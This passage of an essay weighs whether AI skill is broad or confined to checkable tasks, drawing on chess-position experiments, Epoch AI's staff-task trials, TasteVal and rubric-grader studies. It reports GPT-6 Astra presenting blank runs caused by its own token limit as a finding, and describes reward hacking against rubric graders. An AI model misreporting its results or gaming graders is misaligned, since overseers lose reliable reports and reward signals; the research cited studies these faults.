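A more direct test is to give general models positions they can't have seen. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, prepared three groups of 500 positions. The common positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. To make unfamiliar but natural positions, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position and discarded any result found in the database. For the random positions, they scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board.

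The models received each position as a line of text in standard notation and had to give the best move without seeing a list of legal moves. Stockfish then calculated how much worse the move was than the best available, in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000, or ten pawns, and counted each illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Each cell below gives the share of illegal moves and the average loss.

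| Model and reasoning setting | Common | Unfamiliar but natural | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0 per cent, 56 | 21.0 per cent, 441 | 65.0 per cent, 838 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest | 0.2 per cent, 14 | 8.2 per cent, 207 | 51.6 per cent, 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest | 2.2 per cent, 35 | 17.0 per cent, 434 | 72.0 per cent, 830 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0 per cent, 9 | 0 per cent, 70 | 12.4 per cent, 287 |

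(The GPT-5 rows use a second move notation that the researchers requested as a check, and the results in the first were similar.)

Every model played worse as the positions became stranger. But the comparison between companies used the lowest reasoning settings, and the setting makes a large difference. With moderate reasoning (last row), GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the first two groups, and its average loss in positions missing from the database was less than a pawn.

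The rise in average loss is partly due to the positions themselves. Leela, which only plays chess, went from a loss of about 4 in its best group to 54 in its worst, a factor of 14. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the factor was about 25. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, and they base their argument mainly on the illegal moves. The rules are the same in every position, so someone who knows them should play more slowly on an unfamiliar board but not make more illegal moves.

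Differences in how often the player to move was in check complicate this evidence. That player was in check in 54 per cent of the random positions but only 0.4 per cent of the common ones, and a player in check must get out of it immediately. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 22 per cent of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9 per cent of the other random positions. Almost all of its illegal moves in random positions therefore came when it was in check, which was also a recurring problem in the Kaggle games.

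Check alone doesn't explain the failures either. The player to move was also in check in 17 of the unfamiliar but natural positions, and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning gave a legal move in all of them. If it had failed as often as it did in random positions, the chance of this would have been only about 1.5 per cent. Either the strangeness of the random positions made legal moves harder for it to find, or those positions contained harder checks.

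Claude's illegal-move rate is too high because the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens. In 200 of the 500 random positions, it began writing out its reasoning instead of giving its move and reached the limit. Excluding those answers, 54 per cent of its moves in the random positions were illegal.

Nobody gave the same positions to people. In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase described how chess players rely on recognising familiar groups of pieces. Random positions contain few of these, so people would probably choose worse moves too. It is less clear whether they would also break the rules. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for double checks on boards that showed letters instead of the usual symbols. The players slowed down, but their error rate stayed below 1 per cent. That task was much simpler than choosing a move from a line of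 text.

Pleiss and colleagues suspect that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. Each additional 1,000 tokens reduced GPT-5's loss by 22.5 per cent in common positions but only 3.8 per cent in random ones. Yet GPT-5 wrote about 17,000 tokens for each random position, five times as many as for a common one, and its illegal moves fell from 65 per cent to 12. Since the model can't have memorised answers to positions that have never occurred, it seems more likely that it was working out the consequences of the rules, slowly and with mistakes.

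### Breadth or familiar patterns

One reading of these results is that a model that plays chess at a rating of around 2000 without having been built for it has a breadth that no chess engine ever had. The same model can play chess, explain checkmate and help with a tax return. Hofstadter expected the chess champion to be a general program, but general programs arrived decades after the champion programs and still lose to chess engines.

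If chess skill comes from a broad ability to reason, it is hard to explain why GPT-5.5 plays so much worse than GPT-5.4, or why a 2023 model that can't reason in words outranks many later ones that can. Differences in training data might explain both, but then chess skill depends more on exposure to chess than the reasoning explanation suggests. Outsiders also don't know how much chess training Google or OpenAI gave their latest models. If Gemini had a lot, its rating is more evidence of that training than of broad ability.

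The second reading is that models fail to apply known rules on an unusual board because they depend on familiar patterns. This fits the illegal moves that become more common late in games, and the success of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by prediction alone. It fits less well with GPT-5's 500 legal moves in 500 positions that were not in the database. In the Kaggle tournament, the models were about level after the opening, and the strongest pulled ahead in the middle of the game, when most positions are new. A model that could only recall known positions would do best at the start.

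Both readings could be partly right, since one concerns how many tasks a system can do and the other how well its skill at a task holds up when conditions change. Morris and colleagues made much the same distinction when they denied that range without reliability was enough for AGI. Moderate skill at chess also doesn't make generality much more likely, because a system that was good only at checkable tasks might well play at this level too. Chess has exact rules, a definite result and an enormous written record.

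Pleiss and colleagues suggest two further experiments. One is to give models the list of legal moves, which would separate poor judgement from failure to apply the rules. The other is to test people on the random positions. If people working from the same line of text also overlooked checks, the models' illegal moves would be much weaker evidence against generality. If even beginners rarely overlooked them, the models would lack a skill that people learn in their first week of chess.

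## Tasks whose answers can be checked, and work where they cannot

Some people accept neither the comparison with Deep Blue nor the claim of general intelligence. They think recent systems have real ability well beyond any one game, but that this ability is strongest on tasks whose answers can be checked quickly and reliably, and weaker elsewhere.

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) writes that AI has changed programming, mathematics and weather forecasting, which all meet three conditions: plenty of data, fast feedback, and clear right and wrong answers. Feedback stops small errors from compounding, which he illustrates with the race to fly in 1903. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his design didn't scale up from his models, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights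 tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built an aeroplane that relied on constant correction. Mukunda thinks writing doesn't meet the conditions, and neither does curing cancer, because living systems take years to respond to an experiment.

Neither of Mukunda's examples quite supports his argument. Language models learned to write mostly by imitating people, and they wrote passable essays years before they could do olympiad mathematics, so feedback can't fully explain what they are good at. Slow experiments hold back human cancer researchers too, and nobody concludes from this that human intelligence is narrow. Mukunda's main point is about how much intelligence is worth. He expects its returns to fall because people apply it first where feedback is best, and that could be true even of a perfectly general machine.

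William Benzon wrote in December 2026 that mathematics combines two kinds of computation, one like chess and one like language. AlphaProof fits this fairly well, since a network trained on text proposed steps and a search tried them out. If Benzon is right, success in mathematics is better evidence of wide ability than success in chess was, but it may still rely partly on chess-like computation that has no counterpart in tasks such as negotiating a contract.

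### Reassurance and alarm

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky drew almost the same boundary as Mukunda and found it frightening. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium is 90 per cent enriched, so the stockpile isn't immediately deadly, but the production line may soon be able to enrich uranium further.

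Yudkowsky also called the hypothesis a canary in a coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. But people had named the chess championship in advance too, so his naming the hypothesis in advance matters less than his claim about the methods. That claim is more plausible than it would have been for Deep Blue, because Claude already does much other work, but a single proof can't establish it.

Just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. They badly misjudged how hard the problem was for AI, but we can't infer much from their mistake about how well the methods behind the proof will work on other tasks.

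Williams contrasts Yudkowsky's alarm with the possibility that the ability needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mukunda takes comfort in the work that falls outside checkable tasks, such as building power grids and supply chains, which nobody can do by thinking alone. Yudkowsky worries about AI research, which he counts among the checkable tasks. If he is right, AI could improve quickly at producing its own successors, and they might not have the same limits.

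### Trying to automate a research institute

Epoch AI used its own staff's work to test the boundary between tasks whose answers can be checked and those whose answers cannot. In a first round in October 2026, its staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements Epoch would apply to a member of staff, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

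*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements. In the November round, which covered newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so these easier-to-mark tests did not show the 17-point difference in ordinary work.

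A model can meet 82 per cent of the requirements across a set of tasks and still complete none of them. If a task has ten necessary requirements, and a model meets each one 82 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task only 14 per cent of the time (0.82¹⁰), assuming the failures are independent. A model that meets each requirement 65 per cent of the time completes the task about 1 per cent of the time, and one that meets each requirement 99 per cent of the time completes it 90 per cent of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, and some requirements are much harder than others, but the example shows why a model can improve a lot and still need its work checked.

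The failures mostly support the third view. In October, models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a badly overcrowded chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style.

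In November, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That last fault may be the most serious, because a model that can't tell a good research article from its own mediocre draft gains little by writing more drafts.

There are two reasons not to make too much of these failures. First, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Second, a system that meets most of the requirements for a research plan, a graphic and an article isn't much like Deep Blue, which couldn't have started on any of them.

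However, Mantell and Stewart also report rapid progress on a task with a definite result. They say that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty.

### Choosing experiments

Whether Yudkowsky is right to count AI research among the testable tasks depends on the part of the research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight tasks on problems such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each run may use 40 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful Nvidia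 chip, and 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks as the models under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

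Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it could typically match in about 17 hours what took an expert 40. This estimate comes from only eight tasks, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

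This is very different from a chess engine's success. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify. Scoring a submission typically takes less than ten minutes, and the scores contain little noise. To find out how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder version, and they would presumably have slowed down too.

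Without the scores, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often made them from public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. The older model mostly held out some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. A capable researcher can therefore make a task more checkable than it was at the start, and the newer model was apparently better at this.

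Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality, and none of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a major component that was missing from the existing literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. About 72 per cent of their submissions combined known components, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe, and 8 per cent changed the structure of a component. But the experts judged evidence better. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result, a weakness that recalls Astra's mistake with the blank answers at Epoch.

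Another part of the study bears on Frank's argument that thought alone can't reveal what an experiment will find. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess that the score wouldn't change and the limit set by random noise. But Frank was talking about mountains and societies, while these experiments were run on computers and the models had a record of similar ones to learn from.

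TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, and nobody has a ten-minute test for that. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests more directly whether AI can automate AI research, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that early results suggest it can't yet. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need full automation, because faster experiments alone would speed up progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill grows as fast in real laboratories, where experiments are much larger and messier, as it does on TasteVal.

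### Freelance projects and laboratory proteins

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using freelance projects that clients paid for in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in less than a year. Claude Fable 5 set the record, and Anthropic has since released newer versions. Some of the rise came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticised each draft.

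A rate of 15.8 per cent means that Fable 5 fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. This does not show that it lacks general intelligence, just as failing the mathematical olympiad would not. Hardly any individual could design a ring, animate an advertisement and draw up a floor plan to a professional standard. Because the index compares one system with many specialists, it is a poor test of whether AI is as general as a person, though it is a good measure of how much paid work AI can take over.

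The pattern of failures doesn't neatly fit the checkable-task view either. Models finish some digital art in minutes, even though art has no right answer. They can't yet transcribe music, although anyone who reads music can compare the notes with the recording. Some failures that seem to occur because the work is hard to check may instead reflect weakness at hearing, seeing or operating software. In programming, tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but success on the index doesn't fall as human working time rises.

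One failure shows what can go wrong when work is difficult to check. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, which only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed.

Evidence from the physical world is scarcer. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2, about 11 per cent, attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). That rate is hard to judge without knowing how specialised design software would do on the same targets. The result extends the evidence on language models beyond proofs and programs, but a binding test still gives a fairly clear answer, even if it is much slower than checking a proof in Lean. A designer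 who can order hundreds of candidates can also tolerate nine failures in ten. Attaching to a target is only an early step toward a medicine, and because the model did only the design work, the result isn't evidence about manual work.

### Whether graders can move the line

If a task must have an exact answer to count as checkable, most work will never qualify. Developers have tried to get round this by using language models as graders. For each question they write a rubric with a number of points for each requirement, and a model decides which ones an answer meets. The reward is

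points earned / points available

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for naming possible causes. An answer that advises emergency care and names possible causes, but doesn't ask how long the pain has lasted, earns 7 of the 10 points, or a reward of 0.7.

Rubric training closely resembles Shannon's formula for scoring a chess position, which also adds up points assigned by hand to features that tend to go with success. When a chess formula valued the wrong things, the program lost games, but rubric training has no equivalent result to expose a bad rubric.

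Training with rubrics can still work when answers cannot be checked exactly. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. Compared with training on a single overall mark from a grader, their best method improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one experiment in which combining exact checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone, and another in which models trained with rubrics to follow complex instructions also improved on agent tests they hadn't trained for.

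Difficulties appear when a model gets good at satisfying its grader's requirements. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the requirements that the grader had newly counted as met. They classed a credit as false only if all three models rejected it. They also had judges who did not see the rubric compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on a seven-point scale.

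| | Weak grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|
| False credits, medicine | rose from 39 to 65 per cent | 15 to 21 per cent, no upward trend |
| False credits, science | rose from 63 to 75 per cent | 19 to 28 per cent, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

A grader might give false credit by accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, inferring a statement that the answer never made, or accepting an answer that was merely on the right general topic. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

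The last two rows are more worrying, because training made the answers worse overall even with a grader that applied the rubric well. In medicine, leading models that used the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is the way people write rubrics. About 90 per cent of the rubric points rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9 per cent depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention.

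This casts some doubt on the earlier success. HealthBench also uses rubrics that mostly reward answers for what they contain, so part of the 31 per cent gain could be hollow in the same way. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable because that test is multiple-choice. Three people worked on both papers, so the criticism does not come from a rival group. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence also has limits, since they trained small, old models, ran each training set-up only once, and relied on AI judges even for the comparison without a rubric.

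Researchers are trying to fix rubrics that models can exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never trains against exactly the same one twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for faults in the rubric and corrects them before training starts. Both might help, but somebody still has to know what good work looks like, and the grader has to be able to recognize it.

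The second condition is hard to meet for the kind of work in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on earlier models. On newer models it passed far too many projects: 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's when people passed 6.25 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.33 per cent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The explanation given is that judging a 3D design requires operating the design software, which the models did badly. For such work, AI grading may have to improve together with AI's ability to do the work, whereas Lean could check proofs long before any model could write interesting ones.

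### Results that would change the comparison

The boundary is therefore a matter of degree, and it shifts over time. The chess comparison would fit better if models kept improving at mathematics, programming and games while their results on freelance projects and Epoch's tasks levelled off. The sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index is so far evidence against such a plateau. The comparison would also be stronger if progress in each occupation came only after a company had built a separate rubric and grader for it, much as AlphaZero was trained separately for each game.

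The chess precedent would fit worse if rubric training in one field produced answers in other fields that people preferred without seeing any rubric. It would also fit worse if models matched experts on a version of TasteVal in which neither side knew how its work would be scored. Success on new tasks that an employer picked at random from its ordinary work, including tasks that models can already do, would be even stronger evidence.

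The previous calculation for three related milestones left a 25 per cent chance that a system was general. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a general system would have a 60 per cent chance of meeting Epoch's standard on most of a fresh set of tasks, and a system good only at checkable tasks would have a 5 per cent chance. A pass would then raise the chance that the system was general from 25 per cent to 80 per cent, and a failure would lower it to about 12 per cent. A failure would change the estimate less because many generally intelligent people would also fail a week's work at a research institute.
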